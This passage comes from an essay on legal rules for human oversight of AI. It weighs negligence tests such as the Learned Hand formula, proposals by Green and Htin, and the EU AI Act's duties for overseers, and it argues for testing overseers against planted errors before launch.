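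His demand for evidence is well founded, given how few of Anthropic's paid testers refused a plainly dangerous command. But the claim that people cannot oversee is too sweeping for AI agents. In the experiment with the auditor's report, people with better information approved far fewer unsafe requests, so how well people oversee agents depends partly on design. Institutional review could also fail if an agency tested its reviewers when they were fresh and unhurried, won approval, and then tripled their workload. Approval should therefore cover the workload as well as the software, and lapse if the workload changes much. Private companies have no equivalent of a democratic vote, but a regulator or an independent auditor could examine the same evidence.

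Policymakers have not generally followed his advice. In May 2026, Spatola wrote in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop was quickly becoming the default safeguard in American rules for government AI.

### A negligence rule for oversight

Htin would keep human oversight but change what counts as negligence. He starts from a test named after the American judge Learned Hand, under which a party is negligent if it omits a precaution and:

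B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, L is the size of the loss, and P is the amount by which the precaution would reduce the probability of that loss. For the second overseer in the earlier example, B is £60,000 and P × L is 5% of £2 million, or £100,000, so the company would be negligent if it did not hire her.

Htin argues that the formula breaks down when a person has to verify something she cannot perceive, because no amount of effort is enough and B approaches infinity. That is true of a clinician's effort, but the hospital could require a second test or decide not to use the system, and the burden of either precaution is finite. The hospital is therefore not excused just because the clinician's task was impossible, even though she is.

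His proposal would require organisations that use AI to design the work around what people can do. For example, a court might ask a judge to record her own reasoning before she sees an algorithm's risk score. Employers would also have to train overseers on how the system fails as well as how it normally works. Developers would face a rebuttable presumption of negligence if their system caused harm that nobody could explain. They could rebut it by proving that they had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. Employers and developers would both have to keep monitoring the system after release and report serious failures.

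The presumption would help victims, who rarely have access to a system's records. But Green's criticism of oversight policies applies to the defence too, because a developer could produce every document the standard requires for a system whose overseers catch almost nothing. The presumption also covers only developers, so a customer harmed by a badly staffed employer would apparently still have to prove that the employer neglected the design of the job.

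| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What an employer would have to show | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Overseers have competence, training, authority and support | Too little time for each check |
| Duties on stress at work | In force in the EU, Britain and Australia | It assessed the risks of the job and acted on them | Errors that even a rested overseer cannot see |
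| Green's proposal | Not law | Before adoption, that the system is appropriate and the oversight works | A heavier workload after approval |
| Htin's proposal | Not law | It designed the job around human abilities, trained people for failures and reported incidents | Good paperwork and a poor catch rate |

Before launch, an employer can test its overseers by giving them their normal workload with planted errors. The results would be useful evidence under any of these rules. If the overseers catch 14% of the errors, the employer knows they are not an effective safeguard, and the manager who approves the launch anyway should answer for that choice. An employer that never runs the test should not be treated more leniently, because it could easily have found out.
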